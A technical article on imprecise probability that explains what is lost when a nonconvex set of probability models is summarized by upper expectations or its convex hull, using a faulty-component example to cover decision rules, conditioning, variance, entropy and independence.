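# Information lost when nonconvex uncertainty is summarized by upper expectations

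## Sets of models, upper expectations and the convex hull

An upper expectation summarizes uncertainty when someone is considering several probability distributions and has no good grounds for choosing one. For each quantity of interest, such as a repair bill or the chance of an accident, the upper expectation is the largest expected value under any of the distributions. The lower expectation is the smallest. Both belong to imprecise probability, a branch of statistics and decision theory that works with sets of distributions rather than a single distribution.

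A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Adding the missing mixtures to a nonconvex set leaves the upper expectation of every quantity unchanged, so the upper expectations don't show whether those mixtures were in the original set. For example, a person who holds that one of two distributions is correct has the same upper expectations as a person who would also accept any mixture of the two. Whether this loss matters depends on how the upper expectations are used.

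A small example shows how this happens. A machine component comes from one of two production lines, and the paperwork is missing. Components from one line develop a fault in a standard test with probability 0.1 (model A), and those from the other with probability 0.9 (model B). Nobody knows how the supplier chooses the line.

Averaging the two into a fault probability of 0.5 would imply unjustified confidence about repeated tests. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) illustrates the problem with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who gives heads probability 1/2 and treats the tosses as independent must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will bring between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, despite knowing nothing about the coin's bias. The problem is worse for the component. A million tests of parts from one line would produce about 100,000 faults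 under A and about 900,000 under B, but under the averaged model the total is almost certain to be near 500,000, which neither line could plausibly produce.

### Models and gambles

A *model* is one probability distribution over outcomes or, for a system that runs over time, over entire runs. With two outcomes, a single number specifies the model, so the possible models form a line segment from 0 to 1, with A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. With three outcomes, they fill a triangle. Quaeghebeur (2024), in *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*, draws this triangle for a match that ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Each corner represents certainty about one result, and every other point is a weighted average of the corners. The general name for these shapes is a simplex.

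A *gamble* is a bounded real-valued quantity that depends on the outcome, such as a cost or a score. For example, the repair bill R is 100 if the component has a fault and 0 if it does not. The expected value of a gamble f under a model p, written E_p(f), is the sum of p(x)f(x) over the outcomes x. The expected value of R is 10 under A and 90 under B.

*Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, by Halpern and Pucella, defines the upper expectation U(f) over a set M of models as the least upper bound of E_p(f) as p ranges over M, and the lower expectation L(f) as the greatest lower bound. For the pair A and B, U(R) = 90 and L(R) = 10. Since L(f) = −U(−f), knowing U for all gambles also gives L. The upper and lower probabilities of an event are the upper and lower expectations of a gamble worth 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For A and B, a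 fault has upper probability 0.9 and lower probability 0.1.

The phrase "for all gambles" matters because bounds on the probabilities of events hold less information than bounds on the expectations of gambles. Halpern compares two descriptions of a bag of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. In the first, at most 50 are blue and at most 50 are yellow; in the second, there are exactly as many blue as yellow. The upper and lower probabilities of every event are the same under both descriptions. But a gamble that pays 1 on blue and loses 1 on yellow has an expected value of exactly 0 when the numbers are equal, while under the two caps its expected value can be anything from −1/2 to 1/2. (Halpern prints −1 and 1, which the caps rule out.) Upper expectations can therefore distinguish some sets that upper probabilities cannot, though there are still sets they fail to distinguish.

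The triangle shows where the failure comes from. The models that give a gamble a particular expected value lie on a straight line. In Quaeghebeur's example, a gamble worth 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss has expected value −1/2 all along the line from (1/4, 0, 3/4) to (0, 1/2, 1/2). As the value increases, the line moves across the triangle parallel to itself, and the upper expectation is the value at which the line is about to leave the set M. The line always touches an outermost point of M last, so dents and holes in M don't affect the upper expectation.

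### Why the hull gives the same numbers

The *closed convex hull* of M, "the hull" for short, is M together with all mixtures of its members and the limits of those mixtures. The hull of A and B is the whole segment from 0.1 to 0.9.

M and its hull have the same upper expectation. To see this, let m = λp + (1−λ)q be a mixture of two models in M, with λ between 0 and 1. Expected value is linear in the model, so E_m(f) = λE_p(f) + (1−λ)E_q(f). A weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so E_m(f) ≤ U(f). The same holds for mixtures of any finite number of models. If a sequence of mixtures converges, their expected values converge to the limit's expected value, so that cannot exceed U(f) either. The hull's upper expectation is therefore at most U(f), and it is at least U(f) because the hull contains M.

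In the example, the expected repair bill at fault probability t is 100t, which is 50 in the middle of the segment and 90 at the B end. For a gamble that pays 100 when there is no fault, the expected value is highest at the A end. For any gamble, at least one end of the segment gives the maximum expected value.

The converse also holds. Halpern states that two sets have the same lower expectation only if they have the same hull. If a model q lies outside a hull H, some flat surface separates q from H. A flat surface in the simplex corresponds to a gamble with a cut-off value, so there is a gamble f for which E_q(f) > U(f). *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) derives the result from Minkowski's separation theorem in finite dimensions, or from the Hahn–Banach theorem more generally, and calls it the Lower Envelope Theorem. The upper expectations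 therefore determine the hull, which consists of every model p such that E_p(f) ≤ U(f) for all gambles f.

For the component, the upper probability of a fault gives t ≤ 0.9, and the upper probability of no fault gives t ≥ 0.1. No other gamble tightens either bound, so the upper expectations recover the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) points out that an interval is the general form for two outcomes. A model with fault probability 0.5 satisfies every bound, although no production line makes such parts.

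One can also start from the numbers alone, without any set behind them. Suppose a function U on gambles has three properties:

- U(f + g) ≤ U(f) + U(g);
- U(af + b) = aU(f) + b for every constant b and every a ≥ 0;
- U(f) ≤ U(g) whenever f never exceeds g.

Then U is the upper expectation of some set of models, a theorem that Halpern and Pucella credit to Huber. Exactly one such set is closed and convex. The first property is an inequality because the left side uses a single model for both f and g, while the right side uses the worst case for each gamble separately. For example, a bill of 100 if there is a fault and a bill of 100 if there is no fault each have an upper expectation of 90, but the two bills always total 100.

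A *credal set* is a nonempty, closed and convex set of models, though usage varies. SIPTA (2026), the learned society for imprecise probability, applies the term in its summer-school slides to any nonempty set, convex or not. With infinitely many outcomes, the definition must also specify the topology in which the set is closed. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), for instance, uses the weak topology. The rest of this section assumes finitely many outcomes.

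### What is lost

Halpern concludes from the one-to-one match that lower expectations are "essentially as good as sets of probability measures" for representing uncertainty. This is right for closed convex sets, but it overlooks some lost information for a set like {A, B}, because lower expectations can't show whether the set also contains mixtures of A and B. The loss is smaller than it might appear, since A and B can still be recovered as the endpoints of the convex hull.

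An extreme point of the hull is one that does not lie strictly between two other points of the hull. If M is compact (in a finite simplex this just means closed), every extreme point of its hull belongs to M. The hull of a compact set in finite dimensions consists of finite mixtures of its members, with no extra limits, so an extreme point e outside M would be a weighted average of at least two models in M. Let m be one of these models. Since m is in M and e is not, they differ, so e lies strictly between m and the weighted average of the others. This contradicts e being extreme.

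So if the original set was closed, one can infer from the interval between 0.1 and 0.9 that it contained both A and B. This inference can fail if the set was not closed. For example, the set of models with fault probability strictly between 0.1 and 0.9 has the same upper expectations but contains neither A nor B.

The upper expectations don't determine which non-extreme models were in the original set. The closed sets with a given hull are exactly those that include all its extreme points and stay inside it. For the component, these include {0.1, 0.9}, {0.1, 0.5, 0.9}, the point 0.1 together with everything from 0.6 to 0.9, and the full interval from 0.1 to 0.9. All of them have the same upper expectation for every gamble. The upper expectations are therefore the same whether a fault probability of 0.5 was deliberately listed for a third production line or is only a mixture of the other two.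 With two outcomes, the upper expectations of a list of fifty models determine only its smallest and largest probabilities.

### "A or B", "any mixture" and the coin

Three claims about the component are easy to confuse. The first, a *disjunctive hypothesis*, is only that A or B is correct. The second is that A, B or any mixture of them is correct, which would be reasonable if the supplier had picked the line by tossing a coin of completely unknown bias. The third is that the supplier tossed a fair coin. This leaves only one model, which gives a fault probability of ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5 for a single test.

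| Claim | Possible fault probabilities | Lower and upper expected repair bill |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.1 and 0.9 only | 10 and 90 |
| A, B or any mixture | everything from 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 and 90 |
| A fair coin decided between A and B | 0.5 only | 50 and 50 |

Upper expectations identify the fair coin, but they cannot distinguish "A or B" from "A, B or any mixture", even though a fault probability of 0.5 is impossible under the first claim and possible under the second.

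Whether to distinguish a set of models from its convex hull depends on what the set represents. Cozman (2013), in *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, describes two views. On a behavioural view, two people with the same lower and upper expectations should count as having equivalent beliefs, and insisting that a set differs from its hull is excessive. On a "sensitivity analysis" view, one member of the set is the true distribution and the set records which candidates remain. Membership is then a matter of fact, and adding mixtures adds candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* likens the set to a committee whose members each hold one distribution. Taking the hull then adds members with opinions that nobody on the committee held.

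The sensitivity view seems natural for a component with missing paperwork, since one particular production line did make the part. The behavioural argument also rests on a premise that needs scrutiny, that a belief affects what a person does only through the expected values of single gambles.

### Why people use the summary anyway

The behavioural view is backed by a general theory of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book. Walley interprets the lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price at which a person is prepared to buy it, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which that person is prepared to sell it. If a ticket pays 100 when the component has a fault, a person with the bounds above buys it at any price below 10, sells it at any price above 90, and does neither in between. Earlier betting accounts of probability, such as de Finetti's, required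 a single fair price for both buying and selling. Halpern remarks that stock markets manage with separate bid and ask prices. If a person's belief consists of these prices, there is no further question about which distributions the person had in mind, and a set of distributions and its convex hull describe the same belief.

Lower expectations can also explain combinations of choices that no single distribution can. In another of Halpern's bags, 30 of 100 marbles are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Ranking the bets by lower expectation gives both preferences, since red scores 0.3 against 0 for blue, and "blue or yellow" scores 0.7 against 0.3 for "red or yellow".

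Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, observes that any set of models, convex or not, has upper and lower expectations, but that linear programming finds them efficiently for credal sets. Linear programming applies because the expected value is linear in the model and bounds on expected values are linear constraints. When there are finitely many bounds, the credal set is a convex polyhedron, as *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016) sets out, and the largest and smallest expected values occur at its corners. SIPTA's slides give an example with three blood groups, where two thirds of the probability follows the distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and the remaining third can be distributed in any way. The resulting set is a triangle with corners (3/6, 1/6, 2/6), (1/6, 3/6, 2/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 4/6). A gamble worth 1, 0 and −1 on the three groups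 has expected values 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 at those corners, so its upper expectation over the whole set is 1/6 and its lower expectation is −1/2.

This advantage has limits. With only two models there is nothing to gain, because one can check both. Credal sets can also be complicated. Cozman gives a network of four yes-or-no variables with a probability interval at each node, and reports that the largest set satisfying those intervals and a standard independence condition has more than 6 million extreme points.

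The simplest reason, and probably the most important for safety work, is that U(f) is a sound upper bound on the expected value of f if the true model is anywhere in the set. The expected repair bill will not exceed 90, whichever line made the part, and taking the hull does not raise that bound. Combining probability with choices that have no probabilities can also force convexity.

According to *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025), machine learning uses credal sets mainly to represent uncertainty about which distribution the data come from and a predictor's uncertainty about its own predictions. In AI safety, Ammann calls for a modelling framework that can hold both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. She does so in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency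 (ARIA). ARIA and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also helped fund *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which works with imprecise beliefs.

Kosoy and Pathak tie their work directly to alignment. An AI system that shares the world with agents as complex as itself cannot count on having an exact model of its environment among its hypotheses, so their learner uses hypotheses that only partly specify the environment. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set in each round. The value of an action is its smallest expected reward over the set.

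*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working agent built on related principles. The agent can combine hypotheses with weights, as with the fair coin, or as a plain union without weights, which is called a Knightian mixture in the paper. It then chooses the action with the best lower expectation. Because only extreme points can affect a lower expectation, the agent stores only those. For a single test of the component, it would discard a third hypothesis with fault probability 0.5 and act as before.

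## Questions the hull answers correctly, and the direction of its errors

An agent that chooses by lower expectations can safely discard the hypothesis with fault probability 0.5, but an engineer who asks whether any line makes parts with that fault probability needs to keep it. Convexity explains the difference, and one can usually check for it before calculating anything.

### The convexity test

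A property of models corresponds to the set S of all models that have it. The claim "every model in M is in S" carries over to the hull of M for all possible sets M exactly when S is closed and convex.

If S is closed and convex and contains M, it also contains every mixture of members of M and every limit of such mixtures, and these make up the hull. Conversely, suppose the claim carries over from M to its hull, whatever M is, and take M = S. Every model in S has property S, so every model in the hull of S must have it too. The hull of S is therefore contained in S, so S is closed and convex.

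If "the fault probability is at most 0.9" holds for every model in a set, it holds throughout the hull, because it describes a closed interval. "The fault probability is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8" holds for A and B but fails for most of their hull. An engineer who plans to identify the line from a few tests relies on a property of this second kind. The interval must be closed because the fault probabilities 0.89, 0.899, 0.8999 and so on are all below 0.9, but their limit is 0.9.

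The same test works for quantities. Let F be a function that gives each model a number, such as an expected cost. F is *quasiconvex* if its value at a mixture of two models never exceeds the larger of its values at those models. Equivalently, the models with F(p) ≤ c form a convex set for every cut-off c. Every convex function is quasiconvex, since it satisfies F(λp + (1−λ)q) ≤ λF(p) + (1−λ)F(q), and a weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one.

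If F is quasiconvex and continuous, it has the same least upper bound over M as over the hull. To prove this, let c be the least upper bound of F over M, and let S be the set of models with F(p) ≤ c. S is convex because F is quasiconvex, and closed because F is continuous. Since S contains M, it also contains the hull, so F never exceeds c on the hull. The least upper bound over the hull can't be smaller than c, because the hull contains M. If M is finite, the proof doesn't need continuity, because the hull consists only of finite mixtures.

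For minima, mixing two distributions must never give a value below the smaller of their two values. Expected value meets both this condition and the one for maxima because it is linear, so the hull preserves the upper and lower expectations of any single gamble. Variance and entropy do not meet the condition for maxima, since mixing can raise them above the larger of the two values.

### One decision, two ways of judging it

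Suppose the owner of the component can either ignore the risk of a fault or repair the component in advance. Ignoring the risk costs 10 if there is a fault and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 10t if the fault probability is t. Repair always costs 4. The *regret* of an option under a model is its expected cost minus that of the best option under the same model.

| Quantity | Under A | Under B | At fault probability t | Maximum over the pair | Maximum over the hull |
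|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ignoring | 1 | 9 | 10t | 9 | 9 |
| Cost of repair | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Regret of ignoring | 0 | 5 | the larger of 0 and 10t − 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret of repair | 3 | 0 | the larger of 0 and 4 − 10t | 3 | 3 |

*Maximin* picks the option with the best lower expectation. For costs, this is the option with the smallest worst-case expected cost, so maximin recommends repair, at 4 against 9. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution with the highest expected cost. Letting nature pick from the hull doesn't raise that cost, because each option's worst case is a single upper expectation, which is the same for the hull as for the original set.

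Randomizing changes nothing here. If the owner repairs with probability r, independently of the supplier's choice of line, the expected cost is 4r + 10t(1−r). For fixed r this is linear in t, so it has the same maximum over the pair as over the hull. The best r is 1, which means always repairing.

In other problems randomizing does help, and the hull still makes no difference. Suppose the owner must put the part in a bin for sound parts or a bin for faulty ones, and the wrong bin costs 10. Always using the same bin has a worst-case expected cost of 9, whichever bin it is. Choosing the bin by tossing a fair coin has an expected cost of 5 under every model. A randomized option's payoff is a weighted average of gambles, so it is also a gamble, and an upper expectation gives its worst-case expected value.

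*Minimax regret* picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Taking the hull doesn't change worst-case regret, even though regret isn't linear in the model, because the best option changes at t = 0.4. If f_a is the payoff of option a (here, minus its cost), then the regret of a under p is the maximum of E_p(f_b − f_a) over alternatives b. Worst-case regret is the maximum of this over models. The order of the two maxima doesn't matter, so worst-case regret is the largest of the upper expectations U(f_b − f_a) over b, and these are the same for the hull as for the original set.

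Regret also passes the convexity test because it is a maximum of linear functions. *Quantum Information on Spectral Sets* (2017) proves this in a setting that covers both quantum states and ordinary probabilities, and describes the geometry. The best achievable payoff, plotted against the model, is a convex curve. The payoff of a fixed option is a straight line that touches the curve from below, and regret is the vertical gap between them.

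Repair also minimizes the maximum regret, which is 3 for repairing and 5 for not repairing. If the owner may randomize, though, the two rules give different answers. Repairing with probability r has regret 3r under A and 5(1−r) under B. These are equal at r = 5/8, where the worst-case regret is 1.875, below the 3 for certain repair. The regret under any mixture of A and B is never higher than the larger of the regrets under A and B, so replacing the two with their hull again leaves the answer unchanged.

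*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) uses another common definition of regret, which compares an option with the best one for the actual outcome rather than the best one for the model. Repair then has a regret of 4 if the part turns out to be sound, and ignoring has a regret of 6 if it turns out to be faulty. The worst-case expected regrets are 3.6 for repair and 5.4 for ignoring. Each is the upper expectation of a single gamble, so the hull preserves these too. But the numbers differ between the two definitions, as does the best randomized option, which now repairs with probability 0.6, so anyone who quotes a regret bound has to state the benchmark.

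### Rejecting an option by comparing it with another

*Maximality* can keep more than one option, because it rejects an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every model. For the component, it rejects no option, since ignoring is better under A and repair is better under B.

In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon count a as strictly better than b when L(f_a − f_b) > 0, where L is the lower expectation. The lower expectation of the difference can settle a comparison that separate bounds on the two acts leave open. In an example from Halpern with two models, one act has expected values 2 and 4 and another has 1 and 3. The ranges overlap, but the first act is better by 1 under both models. If the set of models is closed, maximality depends only on the hull, because L(f_a − f_b) does.

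Troffaes gives a larger example in which maximin and maximality would give the same results if the hull were replaced with its two endpoints. A coin lands heads with probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and there are six options, each with a payoff for heads and a payoff for tails. Maximin picks a guaranteed payoff of 2.35, and maximality rejects two of the six options. One rejected option pays 1/2 on heads and 3 on tails, so its expected payoff is 2.30 at one end of the interval and 1.25 at the other, both below 2.35. The second rejected option has a lower expected payoff at both ends than one of the remaining options.

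The proviso about closed sets can matter. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, describes a choice between an option that pays 1 in one of two states and an option that pays 0.4 for certain. If the probability of the paying state can be anything greater than 0.4 and at most 0.75, the risky option is better under every model, yet both options have a lower expectation of 0.4. Closing the set adds a model under which they tie, so maximality no longer rejects the certain 0.4. This can't happen with a finite list of models.

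### Bounds after an observation

Suppose a sensor raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the part is faulty and 0.2 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault given the alarm is 0.08/0.26, about 0.31, under A and 0.72/0.74, about 0.97, under B. A half-and-half mixture of A and B gives 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. This is more than halfway from 0.31 to 0.97 because the alarm is more likely under B, so B has more weight in the mixture after the alarm.

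Adding mixtures to a set of models doesn't change its bounds on conditional expectations. If m = λp + (1−λ)q and y is the observed event, then E_m(h | y) is a weighted average of E_p(h | y) and E_q(h | y), with weights proportional to λp(y) and (1−λ)q(y), so it lies between them. A conditional expectation is neither convex nor concave in the model, which is why the test has to cover quasiconvex functions. If the lower probability of y is positive, adding limits of mixtures doesn't change the bounds either.

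The *generalized Bayes rule* obtains the same bounds from the lower expectation alone. It sets the conditional lower expectation of h given y to the number μ that solves L(I_y(h − μ)) = 0, where I_y is 1 if y happens and 0 otherwise. The gamble I_y(h − μ) is a purchase of h at price μ that is called off if y doesn't happen. As de Cooman and Zaffalon explain, the solution is unique when y has positive lower probability, and it equals the smallest value that Bayes' rule gives for any model in the hull. For the alarm, μ is 0.08/0.26, because the gamble then has expected value 0 under A and a positive one under B. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) lists the rule among the classical ways of updating credal sets in machine learning.

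The calculation needs expectations of gambles, not just probabilities of events. Halpern's two bags of marbles have the same upper and lower probabilities for every event. But once someone draws a marble and reports only that it isn't red, the lower probability of blue is 0 for the bag where blue and yellow are each capped, and 1/2 for the bag with as many blue as yellow.

If y has lower probability 0, the equation may have many solutions. For example, if parts from line A could never set off the alarm, every μ up to 0.72/0.74 would solve it. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe two conventions. Natural extension uses the smallest value that h can take if y happens, which is 0 here. Regular extension takes the largest solution, and so applies Bayes' rule only to the models that give y a positive probability. The pair and its hull still agree under either convention, because a model that rules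 out the alarm gets no weight in any mixture once the alarm has sounded.

### Gelb's argument for assuming convexity

*An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (Gelb, August 2025) argues that a set of distributions can be assumed convex without loss of generality. The post is part of infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning with imprecise beliefs that Kosoy and others have developed for AI alignment. Gelb gives two reasons for the assumption. The first is that the minimax rule, which minimizes worst-case expected loss, makes the same recommendation for a set as for its closed convex hull. The second is that someone who considers several distributions possible, and has no view on which is likelier, should also consider every mixture of them possible.

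The point about minimax is correct where Gelb applies it. Each of the post's models is a distribution over an agent's entire history of actions and observations, so a mixture of two models means that one is selected at random at the start and used throughout. In a million tests, an equal mixture gives a number of faults near the total expected under A or B, each with probability 1/2, and almost never near the averaged model's 500,000. Every policy has the same worst-case expected loss over the set as over the hull, so the same policy is best for both.

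The point about ignorance is weaker. Someone who doesn't know which line made the part might well think A and B are equally likely, so a mixture can be a reasonable opinion. But on the sensitivity analysis view, the set contains candidates for the truth, and a mixture doesn't become one just because it is a reasonable opinion.

Gelb's conclusion is nevertheless the usual one. In *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, Cozman reports almost unanimous agreement that a person's behaviour can't justify a finer representation than the largest convex set that fits their preferences. The largest set is appealing because it commits the person to the least. Cozman also notes that Kyburg and Pittarelli challenged this consensus, using choices that pairwise comparisons can't capture.

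So the argument holds for one worst-case decision over a fixed set of complete models. It depends on several premises, and each of them fails in some ordinary task:

- The loss is an expected value. A limit on variance, or a requirement that two quantities be independent, is not a bound on one expectation.
- The agent judges options by their worst case, or compares them two at a time. A rule that accepts an option for being the best of several under at least one model can treat a set and its hull differently.
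- The agent isn't trying to find out which model is true. With A and B as separate hypotheses there is something to learn from the tests, whereas a single credal set that contains both doesn't say what there is to distinguish.
- Each model covers the whole run. A step-by-step summary also admits models that switch between A and B from one test to the next, and these are not mixtures of A and B over whole runs.
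- Nobody adds constraints to the set afterwards. If the supplier later guarantees a fault probability between 0.4 and 0.6, that contradicts "A or B" outright, but it is compatible with part of the hull.

The last premise is easy to miss because the guarantee looks like routine new information. An analyst who kept only the hull would narrow the interval and continue, when they should ask which of the two documents is wrong.

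### Which way the errors run

When the hull gives a different answer from the original set, the direction of the error is predictable. The hull contains every model in the set and possibly others, so whatever holds for every model in the hull also holds for every model in the set. An upper bound on risk computed from the hull is therefore sound, though it may be higher than necessary. A claim that some model has a property can be true of the hull but false of the set, because the only models with that property may be ones that the hull added.

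A valid bound can still lead to a worse decision. In the two-bin example, where the wrong bin costs 10, the owner might also be able to scrap the part for 4, or pay 2 for records that identify the line before choosing a bin. With the records, the owner uses the bin for sound parts under A and the bin for faulty parts under B, and the expected cost is 2 + 1 = 3 in both cases. But the hull also includes a line with fault probability 0.5, for which the expected cost would be 2 + 5 = 7 even with the records. Someone who relies on the hull would therefore scrap the part for 4, although buying the records would give an expected cost of 3. The bound of 7 is valid but loose, while the cost of scrapping is exact, so the comparison favors scrapping. Recording the line as part of the outcome would avoid the problem.

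The added models matter in another way in a medical example from De Cooman and Zaffalon. A test detects a disease perfectly, 99% of patients are healthy, and one patient's result is missing. The patient is certainly healthy if only negative results go missing, and certainly ill if only positive results do. De Cooman and Zaffalon allow every mechanism, including random ones in between, so the probability of illness can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose instead the clinic knows that one of the two extreme mechanisms is at work. The bounds are still 0 and 1, but the hull doesn't show that an even chance of illness is now ruled out, or that finding out which mechanism the clinic has would settle the diagnosis.

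De Cooman and Zaffalon defend wide bounds by arguing that further information can refine a cautious conclusion but never contradict it. This holds for conclusions that rule options out. Troffaes observes that shrinking the set of models never makes more options acceptable under maximality or under *E-admissibility*, which accepts an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one model. Enlarging a set to its hull can therefore add acceptable options but not remove any. Maximin has no such guarantee, since the choice under maximin is to ignore the fault with A alone but to repair it with A and B.

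Replacing a closed set of probabilities with its convex hull adds no maximal options, but it can add E-admissible ones. One of Troffaes's six options pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and is the best of the six only if the probability of heads is between 2/5 and 2/3. It is therefore E-admissible when that probability can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.70. If the probability is known to be either 0.28 or 0.70, it isn't the best option under either, and a person who accepts it because it is E-admissible for the hull is relying on a bias that the coin can't have.

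## Variance, entropy, independence and other properties that mixing changes

The models that the convex hull adds can lead to wrong conclusions about variance, entropy, independence and gaps between candidates, even when there is no decision to make. A *false alarm* occurs when a guarantee holds for every model in the original set but fails for an added one. A *false assurance* occurs when only an added model has a useful property.

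### Variance

Let X be 1 if the component has a fault and 0 if it doesn't. If the fault probability is t, the variance of X is t(1−t), which is 0.09 under both A and B. In the middle of the hull, at t = 0.5, it is 0.25. For a mixture m = λp + (1−λ)q,

Var_m(X) = λVar_p(X) + (1−λ)Var_q(X) + λ(1−λ)(E_p(X) − E_q(X))².

The last term comes from the difference between the two means. For the even mixture of A and B, it is ½ × ½ × 0.8² = 0.16, which is the whole increase. It reflects doubt about which line made the part, while the 0.09 is the variance among parts from one line.

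The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. In a box of 100 parts from one line, the number of faults has variance 9 and standard deviation 3, around a mean of 10 under A or 90 under B. Under the even mixture, the variance is 9 + 1,600 and the standard deviation is about 40. A workshop that will learn the line before the box arrives can plan for a standard deviation of 3, so the hull's figure overstates the spread it faces. Someone who wants a component with a variance of at least 0.2 would get a false assurance from the hull. Only the smallest variance is safe to read from the hull, because mixing can't take the variance below the smaller of the two.

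Upper expectations do determine the hull's 0.25, and the derivation also shows what that number is good for. For any constant c,

E_p[(X − c)²] = Var_p(X) + (E_p(X) − c)².

The variance of X is the smallest expected squared distance between X and a constant, and the mean is the constant that gives this minimum. Li, Yu and Zheng (2023), in *On the calculation of upper variance under multiple probabilities*, use a definition of *upper variance* that goes back to Walley. It replaces the expectation with the upper expectation U and takes the smallest value of U((X − c)²) over all constants c. They prove that this equals the largest variance in the hull.

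If m is in the hull, then Var_m(X) ≤ E_m[(X − c)²] ≤ U((X − c)²) for every c, so no variance in the hull exceeds the upper variance. Li and colleagues prove the reverse inequality with Sion's minimax theorem. Because E_m[(X − c)²] is linear in m and convex in c, swapping the minimum over c with the maximum over models does not change the result.

For the component, the expected squared distance from c is 0.09 + (0.1 − c)² under A and 0.09 + (0.9 − c)² under B. The larger of the two is smallest at c = 0.5, where both equal 0.25. The even mixture has mean 0.5, so its variance is also 0.25.

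So 0.25 is the lowest squared error anyone can guarantee with one fixed guess made before learning the line. It is a sensible measure of risk for a person in that position, but a poor measure of how much parts from one line vary.

Li and colleagues illustrate upper variance with a stock whose daily return has mean 0.1 in a rising market and −0.1 in a falling one, with variance 0.4 in both. The upper variance is 0.41, so taking the convex hull adds only 0.01 in this example. They also show that the upper variance of a longer list of models equals the largest upper variance of any pair on the list, so it is enough to check pairs.

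### Entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is and, in bits, equals the sum of −p(x) log₂ p(x) over the outcomes x. Models A and B each have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, but the hull reaches 1 bit at fault probability 0.5. As with variance, mixing can raise entropy but can't lower it below the smaller of the two values. The bound "at least 0.47 bits" therefore also holds for the hull, while "at most 0.5 bits" produces a false alarm because the hull violates it even though both models satisfy it. An engineer who wants a full bit of randomness from each test would get a false assurance from the hull, since neither model provides that much.

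The effect is more troublesome when entropy is used to select a model. The maximum entropy principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints. For A and B it gives a tie. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) considers an event whose probability is either 0.1 or 0.95. The entropies are 0.47 and 0.29 bits, so the principle selects 0.1, but when applied to the convex hull it selects 0.5.

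Grünwald calls 0.1 a dangerous guess and finds 0.5 more reasonable, even though 0.5 is certainly not the true probability. This is because of how the guess will be scored. Under *logarithmic loss*, a forecaster announces a probability for each outcome, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. If the event has probability t and the forecaster announces q, the expected loss is −t log₂ q − (1−t) log₂(1−q).

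| Announced probability | Expected loss if the truth is 0.1 | Expected loss if the truth is 0.95 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 3.90 | 0.29 | 3.90 |

No announcement has a worst case below 1 bit. Suppose the forecaster announces some q other than 0.5. If the true probability t were 0.5, the expected loss would exceed 1 bit, because only announcing the true probability minimizes expected logarithmic loss. For a fixed q the expected loss is linear in t, so its value at 0.5 is a weighted average of its values at 0.1 and 0.95, and at least one of those must also exceed 1 bit. By the same argument, 0.5 is the best announcement for A and B.

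Grünwald proves a general version for constraints that fix the expected values of given quantities. The distributions that satisfy such constraints form a convex set, and the one with maximum entropy also minimizes the worst-case expected logarithmic loss. "Either 0.1 or 0.95" is not a constraint of this kind, and the forecast that minimizes the worst-case loss is the maximum entropy distribution in the convex hull, not the one in the set itself.

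Grünwald also interprets the loss in terms of gambling. Suppose a gambler divides all their capital between two tickets in every round, one for each outcome, and a winning ticket pays twice its price. An even split leaves the capital unchanged. If the gambler always puts 0.1 of their capital on the event and 0.9 against it, and the event has probability 0.1, their capital is multiplied by about 1.45 per round over many rounds. If the event has probability 0.95, the factor is about 0.22, and the gambler soon loses almost everything.

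The gambler's 0.5 is a way of dividing money, and Grünwald warns against treating a maximum entropy distribution as a guess at how the data arise. Treating 0.5 as a guess at how the component's test results arise would create the same unjustified confidence about repeated tests as averaging A and B.

### Independence

Suppose faults in two parts from the same line are independent under each model. Both parts are faulty with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under A and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under B, so the even mixture gives 0.41. Under that mixture each part has a fault probability of 0.5, so independence would give 0.25. Finding a fault in the first part raises the probability of a fault in the second from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, because the first fault is evidence for line B.

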